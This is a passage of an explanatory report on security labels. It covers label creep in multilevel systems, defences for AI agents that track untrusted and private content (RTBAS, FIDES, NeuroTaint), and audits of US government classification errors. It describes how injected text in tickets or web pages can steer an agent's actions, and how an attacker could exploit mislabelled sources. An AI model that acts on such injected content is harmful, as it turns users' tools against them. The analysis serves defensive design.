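Bell and LaPadula closed the gap without letting labels rise. Under what they called the tranquility principle, no operation may change the label of a file in use. Together with their ban on writing to files with lower labels, this keeps the office dictionary unclassified, so everyone can read it, but the analyst can't add her word while she works on the secret report.

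Many other harmless operations fail for the same reason. Landwehr concludes that the model's main problems lie in what it forbids rather than what it allows. Military work often requires passing information to lower levels, which the rules block. In an example from Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security*, intelligence staff identify a target and tell the mission planners, who brief the units in the field, who share details with maintenance crews. Each group tends to work at a lower level than the one before.

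Bell and LaPadula allowed for this with trusted subjects, programs exempt from the ban on writing to lower levels because someone has judged that they won't leak information. The classic example is a word processor that an analyst uses to cut a top secret report down to a secret one. Landwehr notes that the model gives little guidance on which programs should be exempt. Designers had to either severely limit what users could do or rely heavily on programs that the model's rules didn't constrain.

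Another answer was to keep the levels on separate machines. Military bases now commonly have one computer for each level, with a keyboard and screen that can be switched between them and one-way links that carry data only to higher levels. Everything on a machine has the same label, so a join there never raises a label. But this duplicates equipment, and the separate systems are awkward to keep synchronized. Britain's Royal Air Force spent ten years and £500 million on a stores system with one database for goods such as jet fuel and another for secret items such as nuclear bombs. By the end, almost all the secret information had stopped changing, and the air force put it on a CD and locked it in a safe.

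*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes the American attempts to do better. An Air Force review in 1969 judged the risks and limitations of ADEPT-50 too great, and several projects that had planned to use it wound down. In 1972 an expert panel estimated that the lack of secure multilevel computers was costing $100 million a year. The Air Force then backed a plan to rebuild the Multics operating system around a small security core, but the funding had collapsed by 1976. The government turned to grading commercial products against criteria known as the Orange Book. Government and industry invested heavily, but both largely abandoned the criteria and the security model behind them.

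Strict labels explain only part of this. Cryptosmith also points to the cost of government evaluations and of blocking covert channels, which are hidden routes, such as file names or the amount of free disk space, that one program can use to signal to another. But it calls the restriction to upward flow the fundamental problem.

### Why language models make creep worse

In a conventional program, an analyst can often tell from the source code that one variable never affects another. Analysts can't do this with a language model, so FIDES in its basic form assumes that everything the model has read affects every output. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *RTBAS* that this assumption makes label creep worse than in ordinary software, because a single private or untrusted item can cause needless prompts for harmless calls for the rest of the conversation.

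Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, give some idea of how often that assumption is wrong. Their benchmark, TaintBench, has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content from an untrusted source reaches or influences a sensitive action. In the other half it doesn't, though the agent may read the content and take the action in the same run. The researchers tested a version of FIDES that treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of influence. It raised false alarms in 106 of the 200 scenarios without influence, even though it had the benchmark's own list of sources and sensitive tools.

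They designed many of those scenarios to catch this mistake, so 53% is not an estimate for everyday work. Oddly, the FIDES version also missed 92 real influences, though a rule that assumes influence everywhere should not miss any. Forty of those misses came from four frameworks on which it raised no alarms at all, which suggests the setup there was faulty.

### Hiding what the next step doesn't need

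One remedy is to work out which parts of the conversation matter for the next step and hide the rest. RTBAS, the system that Zhong and colleagues built, does this in five steps:

1. The software divides the conversation into regions, each with its own label.
2. A screener picks the regions that the next step needs.
3. The software joins the labels of those regions. Call the result *L*.
4. It blanks out every region that *L* doesn't cover, and the model plans its next call from what is left.
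5. If the policy for that call doesn't accept *L*, the user has to confirm it.

For the meeting room, the screener should pick only Dana's request. *L* is then (trusted, public), the software blanks out the tickets, and the agent books the room without a prompt.

Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners. One is a second language model that lists which of the numbered regions are relevant. The other uses the attention scores of a small open model to estimate how strongly each word of the conversation affects the output. A small neural network then uses those estimates to classify each region as relevant or not, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

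Security does not depend on the 19% error rate, because the model sees only what *L* covers, so the label on its output is never too permissive. If the screener overlooks an untrusted region that matters, the software blanks that region out and the agent has to manage without it. If the screener picks an untrusted region that doesn't matter, the label becomes too strict and the user may get a needless prompt. The regions themselves still need correct labels. RTBAS treats a region with no label as trusted and public, so it would never blank out unlabelled text from an attacker.

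On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. In one case, it didn't track a possible injection in text that the user had written and that carried a trusted label. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and by 7.4% with the attention screener. The fall was much steeper on the Slack tasks, where the agent completed 22% and 33% with the two screeners. Many of those tasks ask the agent to read a web page and act on what it finds, so the action does depend on untrusted text and the strict label is right. The test also skipped every call that failed the policy check, so letting a user approve some of them would increase task completion.

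To test the screeners on private data, Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks about shopping, payments and flights. Asking the user before every call led to needless prompts in 11 of them. The language-model screener reduced this to 3 and the attention screener to 6. Each screener also failed to ask in 4 tasks where private data was needed. The language-model screener identified the exact categories of private data behind a call 70% of the time. The attention screener did so 57% of the time, no better than assuming that every call uses all of them. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, either screener roughly doubled the time and cost of a task.

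### Keeping the context clean

FIDES hides results with stricter labels in variables so that it doesn't have to guess which results mattered, but this works less well when the task depends on the hidden text. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons and buy any special ingredients. The planning model could pass the shopping list to the shop without reading it, but the list still comes from a stranger's web page, so either the shop's policy has to allow untrusted arguments or the user has to approve the purchase.

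A planner that can see the labels can also do its work in a better order. ADEPT-50 gave its strictest labels to files created late in a session, and an agent's late tool calls tend to get strict labels in the same way. If Dana's agent books the meeting room before it opens the tickets, the booking needs no approval. Kolluri and colleagues designed their planner to take labels into account and avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. Reordering can't make a label too permissive, because the agent hasn't yet read the untrusted text when it acts, but it can't help when a sensitive action depends on that text.

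Starting a new session for each unrelated job is the agent's equivalent of logging out of ADEPT-50. It resets the context label, but the agent loses everything it learnt in the conversation except its saved notes, which keep their labels.

### Errors in estimating influence

A riskier remedy lets the model read everything, then drops the labels of inputs that seem not to have affected the output. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed such a method in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024). As Zhong and colleagues describe it, the method looks for the smallest set of documents that leads to a similar output and keeps only their labels. The number of model calls needed to test every possible set grows exponentially with the number of documents. An optimised version still needs 16 to 64 extra calls for a typical lattice of four to six levels.

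The safety of such a method depends on which output the system uses. If it regenerates the output from the small set alone, the excluded documents can't have contributed any text to it. If it keeps the original output, which the model wrote with all the documents in view, the label is right only if the excluded documents had no influence. Otherwise, a correct source label can be lost before it reaches the output, which is a second kind of error, a propagation error. The weights and thresholds that Ouyang and Hou use for saved memories carry the same risk.

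Cai and colleagues measured how well their tool, NeuroTaint, detects from the log of a finished run whether untrusted content affected each sensitive action. The tool first looks for a unique marker it inserted into the source text, then for shared wording, and then for similar meaning, both in the whole text and in smaller chunks. If it finds nothing, it uses a language model to assess whether the agent would have made the same call with a neutral placeholder in place of the source. This test is for cases where the untrusted text changes which tool the agent uses but leaves no trace in what the agent sends.

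NeuroTaint made 29 errors in the 400 scenarios, 13 of them misses and 16 false alarms.

| Type of scenario | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Influence through text reworded over several steps | 42 | 7 misses |
| Influence on the choice of action only | 40 | 3 misses |
| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 2 misses |
| Influence through borderline wording | 3 | 1 miss |
| Other real influence | 85 | none |
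| No influence, but the same topic | 14 | 14 false alarms |
| No influence, and the model could know the content already | 6 | 1 false alarm |
| No influence, ordinary cases | 180 | 1 false alarm |

NeuroTaint's overall false-alarm rate was 8%, but every time an innocent output shared a topic with the untrusted text, it wrongly traced the output to that text. A support agent would run into this all day, since almost everything it reads and writes is about refunds. NeuroTaint's misses are concentrated in text that the agent has reworded several times, which is where an attacker would want them.

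The real false-alarm rate may also be higher. NeuroTaint normally reports a match in meaning at a similarity score of 0.60, but Cai and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If those policies applied to the harmless scenarios, false alarms were less likely in the test than they would be in real use, where nobody knows in advance which cases are harmless.

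The researchers then asked several language models to review the flagged cases and decide which actions a security filter should block. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, cleared all 16 false alarms but let through 8 of the 187 real influences that NeuroTaint had found. GPT-4.1 mini let through 61 of them.

NeuroTaint is an auditing tool and doesn't set labels while an agent runs. If a system set labels with similar accuracy, its misses would make some labels too permissive and its false alarms would make others too strict, in addition to any errors in labelling the source. Suppose an untrusted source is wrongly labelled trusted 5% of the time, and the system independently misses 6.5% of real influences, as NeuroTaint did. The untrusted label then fails to reach the output with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.935 ≈ 11%. RTBAS avoids the loss from missed influences because it drops a region's label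 only after hiding the region.

### Declassification and endorsement

No method of propagation should remove the untrusted label from the lamington purchase, because the purchase really does depend on the web page. Someone has to endorse the page for this purpose, just as someone has to declassify a secret before more people may read it.

Landwehr describes two ways to lower the classification of a document. Sanitising removes the sensitive parts so that the rest can have a lower level. Downgrading changes only the label, because the old level was higher than necessary. The document's author and a security officer share responsibility for judging whether a sanitised document is safe.

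That judgement is hard to automate. Cryptosmith notes that a Microsoft Word file can retain text its owner tried to delete, and that telling more sensitive information from less sensitive requires some understanding of the subject. A language model can now supply some of that understanding, but text from a stranger may contain instructions aimed at the model checking it.

A badly chosen exception can undo everything the rules guarantee. The computer scientist John McLean showed this with an imaginary computer called System Z. It obeys Bell and LaPadula's two rules, but any user can have the administrator temporarily declassify any file. Every read is then legal, even though anyone can read anything. Bell objected that his model didn't allow labels to change. The usual fix is to let labels change only in ways that respect a stated policy, so the protection depends on how good that policy is.

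Declassification can also happen by accident. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent with one tool that is allowed to send private data and another that returns sent messages and labels them public. If the agent sends the user a message containing private data and then reads the sent messages, the same text comes back labelled public.

The damage from a mistaken exception depends on what the exception covers. Approving one purchase affects only that purchase. Endorsing the recipe page affects the page and whatever the agent derives from it. If the user marks the whole website as trusted, anyone who can edit a recipe there can steer the agent from then on.

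### Whether creep leads to labels that are too loose

Several authors argue that labels that are too strict lead to labels that are too loose. Landwehr argued that if a system such as ADEPT-50 routinely overclassifies files, people will routinely downgrade them, and a mistake or a deliberate leak will be hard to spot among the ordinary downgrades. This is plausible, but he had no figures for it. He also reported that users found ADEPT-50's interface acceptable, although some of his information came from people at the company that built the system.

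Zhong and colleagues make a similar claim about agents, that constant prompts tire users, who then approve harmful requests without thinking or stop using the system. Their experiments, which counted needless prompts, show that a screener can reduce the number of prompts. They don't show that people then make better decisions, because no users took part.

Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of permission prompts is the best figure available, but it doesn't measure how many of the approved calls were harmful. If 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them, and 93% would be on the cautious side. Anthropic also found that users pay less attention as prompts pile up, which supports the argument more directly. But these prompts come from a permission system, not from labels that have drifted towards stricter values.

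There is better evidence that designers loosen rules to avoid confirmation prompts. Since Vista, Windows has given files and programs integrity levels similar to Biba's. Microsoft kept the rule that a less trusted program may not write to a more trusted file. It dropped the rule that a trusted program may not read less trusted data, and it didn't use the levels to protect the base system from users, because that would have meant even more confirmation prompts. The reading rule matters most for an agent because prompt injection begins when the agent reads untrusted text.

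The evidence is weakest for the claim that people who are tired of refusals change the labels themselves. Neither Landwehr nor Zhong and colleagues measured this. People do have a clear incentive to do it, because approving a call removes one prompt, while marking its source as trusted removes every prompt the source would cause. A careless approval also lets through only one call, but a source marked as trusted stays trusted in every later run, including runs nobody is watching.

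## How often government classifiers get labels wrong

Since 1940, US government officials have assigned confidentiality labels by hand under rules that presidents set by executive order. Auditors have checked samples of these labels for decades, so there is an unusually long record of how often people choose the wrong one.

Officials classify information at three levels: Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave.

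### A few decisions, copied millions of times

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. The official who makes it must be able to describe the damage a release would cause and must set a date or event for declassification. Few people have this authority. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification across the government, lists 1,661 delegations of the authority across 19 agencies in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

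Officials usually record their original decisions in a security classification guide, which gives a level, reason and duration for each topic. Everyone else classifies derivatively. When they quote, paraphrase or summarise classified information in a new document, they copy the label from the source or look it up in a guide. In 2004, the Pentagon had 1,059 officials with original authority and more than 1.8 million people with security clearances who could potentially classify derivatively, according to *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

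In fiscal 2014, agencies reported 46,800 original classification decisions and 77.5 million derivative ones, or about 1,660 derivative decisions for each original one, according to ISOO figures cited in Price (2015), *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*. In fiscal 2016, the figures were 39,240 and 55.2 million, or about 1,400 to one, according to Price (2017), *National Archives*.

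These totals are rough because agencies typically count for two weeks in each quarter and scale up, and GAO found that they disagreed about what to count. The National Security Agency's estimate fell from 12.5 million decisions in fiscal 2002 to 7 decisions the following year because it had stopped counting emails. Some officials also report derivative decisions as original. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice’s Implementation* (2013) covers a sample of 25 supposedly original decisions, all of which repeated earlier ones. Derivative decisions may therefore outnumber original ones by even more than the totals show.

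In derivative classification, people propagate labels by hand. Suppose an analyst writes a report from a Confidential cable and a Secret briefing. She marks each paragraph with its own level, called a portion marking, and puts the highest of these levels, here Secret, in a banner at the top and bottom of the page. The report must also stay classified for the longest period that any of its sources requires.

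If the original decision was wrong, every document that copies it is wrong too, even though each copier followed the rules. Copying can also raise a fact's classification level when nobody has made a mistake. A paragraph that mixes Confidential and Secret facts must be marked Secret, and someone who later reuses only the Confidential fact may mark it Secret too. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned of this form of label creep but found no case of it in the documents reviewed.

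### Wrong levels and wrong markings

A document may be classified too high or too low for the information in it, or it may have the right level but faulty markings, such as a missing source. Audits find far more faulty markings than wrong levels, and news reports sometimes combine the two into one error rate.

GAO counted them separately. It examined 111 documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon said these were all the documents those offices had classified in 21 months. GAO hadn't chosen the offices at random, so the results can't be generalised to the rest of the Pentagon. It had expected these offices to comply comparatively well because one of the Secretary's offices had published the department's classification rules. Two analysts separately reviewed each document using a 16-item checklist. They agreed on more than 90% of the items, and a third analyst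 settled the rest.

The analysts questioned the classification of 29 documents, or 26%. They most often doubted whether all the information marked as classified met the criteria. In other cases, a document treated similar information differently, or the stated reason didn't match the content.

The offices replied about 17 of the 29 documents. They conceded that the information in five was unclassified and that a sixth should drop from Secret to Confidential, so they admitted errors in 6 of 111 documents, or 5%. If they had also replied about the other 12 and conceded errors at the same rate, the total would have been about 10 documents, or 9%. The 26% is the share of documents whose levels were questioned, and the share whose levels were wrong may have been much lower.

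Marking errors were far more common. GAO found them in 93 of the 111 documents (84%), though the report's summary page gives 92 (83%). There were 213 errors in all, an average of 1.9 per document. Sources were not properly identified in 42% of the documents, and 25% had improper declassification instructions.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reviewed 141 documents from fiscal 2012, when the department reported more than 8.4 million classification decisions. The auditors chose the documents by judgement, to see a broad range of work, and found 357 marking errors. The table sorts these by type, and the right-hand column is an interpretation of how each error would affect a program that reads labels.

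| Missing or faulty marking | Errors | Likely effect on a program |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the classification | 94 | It can't trace the label back if the source turns out to be wrong |
| Name of the classifier | 87 | No effect on access |
| Level of each paragraph | 61 | It has to apply the level of the whole document to every paragraph |
| Limits on sharing | 46 | It may allow or refuse the wrong readers |
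| Declassification date | 37 | It may lift the restriction too early or too late |
| Overall level | 32 | It has no level to check, or checks the wrong one |

Of the 357 errors, 139 (39%) were in paragraph levels, sharing limits or overall levels, and only these would directly affect who may read a document today. Missing sources would matter later, when someone has to repair the labels that depend on a wrong one.

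A wrong level with perfect markings is the hardest case for a machine. A program can detect a missing banner or a paragraph without a level, and it can stop or apply a strict default. But if someone marks a Secret plan as Confidential in the correct format, the program enforces the wrong level. The Justice Department auditors found no sign of widespread misclassification. They did find several documents with information that shouldn't have been classified, such as a report that mentioned classified FBI material without giving any details, but they didn't publish a count.

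### The range of error rates

Congress asked for more such reviews in the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010. The council of federal inspectors general (CIGIE, 2019) summarises the results from 13 agencies in 2013 and 2016. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) has also done its own reviews for decades, and its *1988 Annual Report* includes a table of discrepancies in the documents it sampled. The Federation of American Scientists' *Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program* quotes ISOO's finding for fiscal 2008 that over 25% of more than 1,000 documents had questionable classifications.

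| Review | Documents | Wrong or doubtful level | Marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, five Pentagon offices, 2006 | 111 | 29 doubtful (26%), 6 conceded | in 84% of documents |
| ISOO, fiscal 2008 | over 1,000 | over 25% doubtful | no figure quoted |
| Defense inspector general, 2013 | 220 | 23 wrong (10%) | 70% had some discrepancy, including wrong levels |
| Justice inspector general, 2013 | 141 | several, no count | 357 errors |
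| State inspector general, 2013 | 34 | 1 too high (3%) | in all 34 documents |
| USAID inspector general, 2013 | 21 | none too high | in 16 documents |
| Energy inspector general, 2016 | 232 | 17 major errors (7%) | 153 errors |
| ISOO, fiscal 2024 | 161 | not counted separately | 34% had some error, including wrong levels |

Inspectors who counted levels they judged wrong found rates between 0% and 10%. The two figures of about 25% count levels that reviewers questioned. The Energy Department's 7% may slightly overstate the rate of wrong levels, because its "major errors" also included incorrect declassification instructions. Earlier, between 2000 and 2005, the department's own reviewers checked more than 12,000 documents and judged only 20 misclassified.

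The smallest samples are weak evidence of the true rate. If 13% of all documents at USAID, the US foreign aid agency, were overclassified, a random sample of 21 would still include no overclassified documents about 5% of the time.

The newest figure, 34% for fiscal 2024, comes from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). It can't be compared with the 25% from fiscal 2008 because it covers every kind of error, most commonly a missing list of sources. The sample was also small and unusual, since ISOO inspected five agencies that year and four of them mainly used secrets that other agencies had produced. By contrast, ISOO's *1991 Annual Report* describes a review of 10,533 documents, the most the office had ever examined in one year.

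Some insiders believe that far more information is overclassified. In 2004 a senior Pentagon security official told Congress that the share might be 50%, counting both information classified at too high a level and information that needed no classification. This was a personal estimate, but document reviews could produce much lower figures because they can miss errors in classification guides. If a guide wrongly lists a topic as Secret, a document that follows it will look correct to a reviewer who relies on the same guide.

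Steven Aftergood, who directed the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, made a related objection to the Justice Department audit. He told Courthouse News that the root of overclassification was "mistakes in judgment about what to classify", and that the auditors had concentrated on administrative matters such as markings. In his view, a secret court opinion may meet every formal criterion and still be something the public should see. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a wrong label, since his standard is broader than the auditors'.

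### Why officials classify too much

Officials have more to fear from a leak than from classifying too much. Staff in several parts of the Justice Department told the department's Office of the Inspector General that they would "err on the side of caution" and classify when in doubt. Some believed that overclassifying had no consequences. The executive order instead requires officials to leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether it needs classification, and to choose the lower level if the doubt is about the level.

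A simple model shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose an official thinks that a fact is sensitive with probability *p*. Releasing a sensitive fact would cost her *L*, and classifying a harmless one would cost her *C*. She does better by classifying whenever

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + L)

If a leak would be 99 times as bad for an official as a needless classification, she will classify anything with more than a 1% chance of being sensitive. If needless classification has no consequences for her, she will classify whenever there is any chance that the information is sensitive. The second case seems close to reality, since in the reviews that CIGIE summarises, no inspector general reported an agency that had rewarded accurate classification or punished an inappropriate decision.

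Following the procedure also takes time. The Treasury's inspector general suggested that some employees hadn't taken the time to mark emails properly, or had replied to a classified email without realising that a reply is a classification decision. In 2016, 97 of the 108 Treasury decisions reviewed contained at least one error, and 71 of the 108 were emails. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division worried that following the full derivative classification procedures would slow their applications for surveillance warrants.

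Copying an earlier document's markings is quicker than assessing the information. The one overclassified document in the State Department sample was a telegram whose author had copied the classification level and markings from an earlier telegram. The department's Office of Inspector General found that the new telegram contained nothing classified and that its author hadn't taken the mandatory training. Justice Department auditors noted that a single marking error in an email can be repeated many times in replies and forwards. FBI staff routinely cited their classification guide as the source of a decision without opening it.

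Software can make such copying automatic. The Energy Department had a tool that marked every message in one classified email system "Secret//Restricted Data", the highest marking the system could handle, whatever the message contained. In its 2013 sample, the Pentagon's inspector general found errors in every email that staff had marked with a similar tool. It often traced wrong classifications to default settings that users had accepted. By 2016 the error rate for Pentagon emails had fallen to 85%, which the inspector general thought might be due to training and to the marking tools themselves. Marking tools can plausibly both prevent and cause errors, since they fill in forgotten fields but also make it easy to accept a wrong level.

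People who do consult a guide may find it out of date. Agencies told ISOO that 67% of the guides in use in fiscal 2008 had not been updated in the past five years, although the rules require a review at least every five years. Because secrets can lose their sensitivity in that time, the Federation of American Scientists concluded that agencies were imposing outdated restrictions on new information. An old guide may still be correct, though, or it may err in the other direction by omitting a newer topic that needs protection.

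Some classification guides are unclear or contradict themselves. The Drug Enforcement Administration's guide had two entries for information that foreign governments provide in confidence. One made it unclassified but sensitive, the other made it Secret, and the guide did not explain when to use each. The Justice Department's general guide classified some combinations of harmless facts but did not specify which.

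All these explanations come from interviews and tracing individual errors. None of the reviews measured how much each cause contributes, so it isn't clear whether new guides, better software or penalties for overclassification would help most.

### Why underclassification is rarely measured

Auditors check only documents that someone has already classified. They can find information marked at too low a level, such as a Top Secret fact marked Secret, but not a secret that nobody marked. The Energy Department's inspector general found no underclassification among 232 documents in 2016, but that result didn't cover the department's unclassified files.

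Checking unclassified files for missed secrets would take far more work than checking classified files for overclassification. Suppose an agency produces a million documents, of which 10,000 should be classified, and staff fail to mark 5% of these. The 500 unmarked secrets would be spread among 990,500 unclassified documents, so a reviewer would have to read about 2,000 documents to find one error. If 5% of classified documents were overclassified, a reviewer would find one error in about every 20.

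Congress also drew attention to overclassification, the only error mentioned in the name of the 2010 act. The 9/11 Commission had criticised overclassification for keeping agencies from sharing information.

Auditors who find an inconsistency may still not know which label is wrong. GAO's analysts searched official websites to see whether the government had treated the information in their sample as unclassified. A match could mean that the document's level was too high, or that someone had published a secret by mistake. The figures therefore can't show that overclassification is more common than underclassification, and they mainly reflect that auditors have looked harder for overclassification.

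### How far the comparison with agents goes

One tool annotation can set the label for everything the tool returns, so it is more like an entry in a classification guide than a marking on a single document. That makes the quality of the guides more relevant to agents than the share of documents with an error. ISOO reviewed nine guides line by line in fiscal 2024 and found faults in eight. Some faults, such as a missing signature, wouldn't affect a label. But two guides didn't give a level for each piece of information they covered, much like a server that leaves some of its tools without annotations. ISOO didn't report how many entries gave the wrong level.

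Classification is also mostly about secrecy. None of the reviews measured anything like an integrity label, so they give no error rate for the kind of mistake that let Farid's ticket steer the support team's agent.

The incentives may also differ. An official who fears a leak tends to choose the stricter label, while a user who is tired of an agent's approval prompts has a reason to choose the looser one. Government labels are often too strict, but that doesn't mean agent labels will be.

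People who read a classified document can question its label. In a 2013 survey by the Pentagon's inspector general, 60% of the 129 derivative classifiers said they had come across similar information classified at different levels. An analyst who receives an unmarked note naming an informant can lock it away and ask a colleague about it, whereas a policy engine only compares the label with a rule.

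But human judgement doesn't always stop an error from spreading. Justice Department staff noticed faulty markings in some of their source documents, but told auditors they didn't know what to do about them. One author copied the fault into a new document and explained it in a footnote.

The largest difference is that an attacker like Farid can look for the wrong label, so an average error rate from a review of documents understates the risk. Suppose he can write to 200 sources, and each independently has a 1% chance of carrying a trusted label by mistake. The chance that at least one is mislabelled is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. He can also try the sources one after another and keep using the first that works. Foreign spies look for badly protected secrets too, but a mislabelled secret doesn't give them control over the person who reads it.

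## How classification errors are found and corrected

Reviewers check only a tiny share of classified government documents for classification errors, and their reason for checking affects what they find. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) issues binding rules to agencies, inspects their compliance, and can require an agency to declassify information. Other checks depend on the agencies themselves, outside auditors, staff who doubt a label, or members of the public who request a record.

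| Check | What starts it | What people examine | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-inspection | A standing duty on every agency | A sample of the agency's own documents | Errors in a classification guide that the inspectors also rely on |
| ISOO inspection | ISOO's choice of agency | Training, guides and recent classified documents | Secrets that nobody marked |
| Inspectors general and GAO | A law or a request from Congress | Documents from selected offices | Other offices, and secrets that nobody marked |
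| Formal challenge | A reader with access who doubts a label | The label in question | Errors that readers overlook or don't want to contest |
| Mandatory declassification review | A request from the public | The records named in the request | Records that nobody outside knows about |
| Appeals panel | A refusal, or no answer within a year | Records still in dispute | Anything that nobody appeals |

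Public requests and appeals can only make a label less restrictive or leave it unchanged. Under the rules on formal challenges, staff can also report information that is wrongly unclassified.

### Agencies that inspect themselves

The CIA's *Agency Annual Self-Inspection Program Data* (2015) reports classification errors by level in unusual detail. The agency's classification specialists reviewed 2,614 documents from its five main business areas and 16 field locations. In a sample of over 2,100, they judged 5.02% overclassified and 3.03% underclassified. Overclassification was most common among Top Secret documents, 17.31% of which were marked too high. Nearly all of those should have been Secret. Only 2.84% of Secret documents and under 1% of Confidential ones were marked too high.

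Portion marking was much worse, with some or all of the paragraph levels missing from 2,227 of the 2,614 documents (85%). Reports meant for outside readers generally had them, while emails, cables and spreadsheets usually didn't.

Two years earlier, the CIA's *Agency Annual Self-Inspection Program Data* (2013) had put overclassification at 17.4% and underclassification at 2.8%. The fall in overclassification from 17.4% to 5.02% may be at least partly due to a change in how the agency chose documents. In 2013 it asked staff for a random sample of what they had produced on four particular days, and about 81% of the sample was internal email. In 2015 records managers helped to collect documents from across the agency. In the 2013 sample, 14.6% of the documents needed no classification. If many of these were routine emails, a sample with less email would show a lower error rate even if classification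 had not improved.

Most audits never check whether unclassified documents should have been classified, but the 2013 inspection covered some of them. Of its whole sample, 1.1% were unclassified documents that should have been Confidential or Secret.

Inspectors from inside an agency know its work, and staff may speak to them more freely. The CIA tells its field offices that inspection visits won't lead to punishment, and believes it gets candid answers as a result. But GAO found that 11 of the 19 Pentagon organisations it examined in 2005 and 2006 skipped the required self-inspections, and only 7 of the 19 regularly reviewed documents. Ten made "staff assistance visits" instead, which produced no official report for tracking faults.

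According to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO)'s *Report to the President* for fiscal 2016, a third of the agencies it had reviewed 10 to 15 years earlier had no self-inspection program, and another third had a very weak one. By 2016, every agency reported having a program. In fiscal 2024, agencies told ISOO that these programs together employed the equivalent of 649 full-time staff.

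### Insiders' figures and outsiders' figures

For each full inspection in fiscal 2016, ISOO examined about 200 documents that the agency had classified in the previous two years. It visited four agencies and found marking errors in 363 of 752 documents, or 48%.

Agencies' own inspections that year covered far more documents but reported on each requirement separately. Of about 89,000 documents, 23.23% did not identify the person who had classified them, and of about 83,000, 29.10% did not meet the rule on listing multiple sources. The share with at least one of these faults could range from about 29%, if the failures overlapped as much as possible, to about 52%, if no document failed both tests. ISOO's 48% falls within that range, although it covers more kinds of error, so there is no clear sign that agencies are more lenient than outsiders about markings.

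Insiders and outsiders may disagree more about classification levels, which require judgement. At the Energy Department, the inspector general found a far higher error rate than the department's own reviewers had found earlier. Yet the CIA's own rate for 2013, 17.4%, is higher than any inspector general's rate of confirmed wrong levels. These reviews covered different documents, so they can't show how much the choice of reviewer matters. To measure that, insiders and outsiders would have to judge the same sample without seeing each other's answers.

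GAO also questioned the Pentagon's own yearly count of classification decisions. The count covers all decisions, right or wrong, so it isn't an error rate, but it is needed to turn an error rate into a number of wrong labels. The National Security Agency's reported count, for example, fell from 12.5 million decisions to 7 decisions. At an error rate of 5%, that drop would reduce the apparent number of wrong labels from 625,000 to less than one.

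GAO found many other inconsistencies in the counting. The Navy surveyed different commands in different quarters and multiplied each count by 429 to account for the units it left out. Special Operations Command counted at the end of the fiscal year, when work was slower. The Army's reported number of original classification decisions rose from 2,056 to 133,791 in one year. The Pentagon responded by having a central office check the figures before submitting them.

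In fiscal 2024, one agency reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but outside inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office found that most were email replies or forwards.

### Challenges and appeals

Readers of classified documents formally challenged their classification 954 times in fiscal 2016, according to ISOO. Agencies overturned the classification at least in part in 167 cases (17.5%) and upheld it in 684, with the rest still open. ISOO's *2017 Report to the President* lists 721 challenges for fiscal 2017, of which 58 (8%) succeeded at least in part. Agencies made roughly 49 million derivative classification decisions that year, so there was about one challenge for every 68,000 decisions.

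The Pentagon reported 677 of the 721 challenges, while six major intelligence agencies together reported 3. ISOO had attributed the Pentagon's large numbers, which came mostly from Pacific Command, to a strong challenge program. If that is correct, the numbers elsewhere may be low because people rarely speak up rather than because labels are rarely wrong. About a quarter of agencies had no challenge procedure in 2016.

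People outside government can request a mandatory declassification review by describing a record precisely enough for the agency to find it. The agency must then consider releasing it. In fiscal 2016, agencies reviewed 248,413 pages this way. They released 47% in full and 37% in part, and kept 15% entirely classified. A request took 260 days on average.

Someone whose request is refused can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. Between May 1996 and the end of fiscal 2016, the panel ruled on 2,597 documents. ISOO reports that the panel released more information in 73% of them, 28% in full and 45% in part. In fiscal 2024 the panel released more information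 in 26 of 33 documents, or 79%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that agencies misclassify three-quarters of their documents. Requesters choose records that they think the government should release, and drop many cases before they reach the panel. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 50,000 of a million documents are overclassified, an error rate of 5%. Suppose also that 5% of the overclassified documents reach the panel, but only 0.1% of the others do:

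- overclassified documents on appeal: 50,000 × 0.05 = 2,500
- correctly classified documents on appeal: 950,000 × 0.001 = 950
- share the panel should reverse: 2,500 / 3,450 ≈ 72%

A reversal rate of about 72% is therefore compatible with a 5% error rate. It would also be compatible with a very different error rate if people appealed in a different pattern.

A reversal doesn't prove that the original label was wrong. A secret about a military operation may have deserved protection in 1961 and be harmless decades later. The panel's figure also counts a document if the panel releases any additional information, even if most of the text stays secret.

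One large appeal can change the result for a whole year. In fiscal 2016 the panel released more material from 88 of 190 documents, or 46%. But 77 of the documents it left unchanged came from a single appeal about summaries of CIA reports. Without that appeal, the share would have been 88 of 113, or 78%.

The panel also prioritizes appeals, partly by whether they involve information it hasn't ruled on before. By fiscal 2024, about 1,200 appeals were waiting, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. The panel decided 14 that year, and staff closed another 44 because the appellant had withdrawn or the appeal didn't qualify. At that pace, the backlog would take about 21 years to clear, even with no new appeals.

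### A search for labels that were too low

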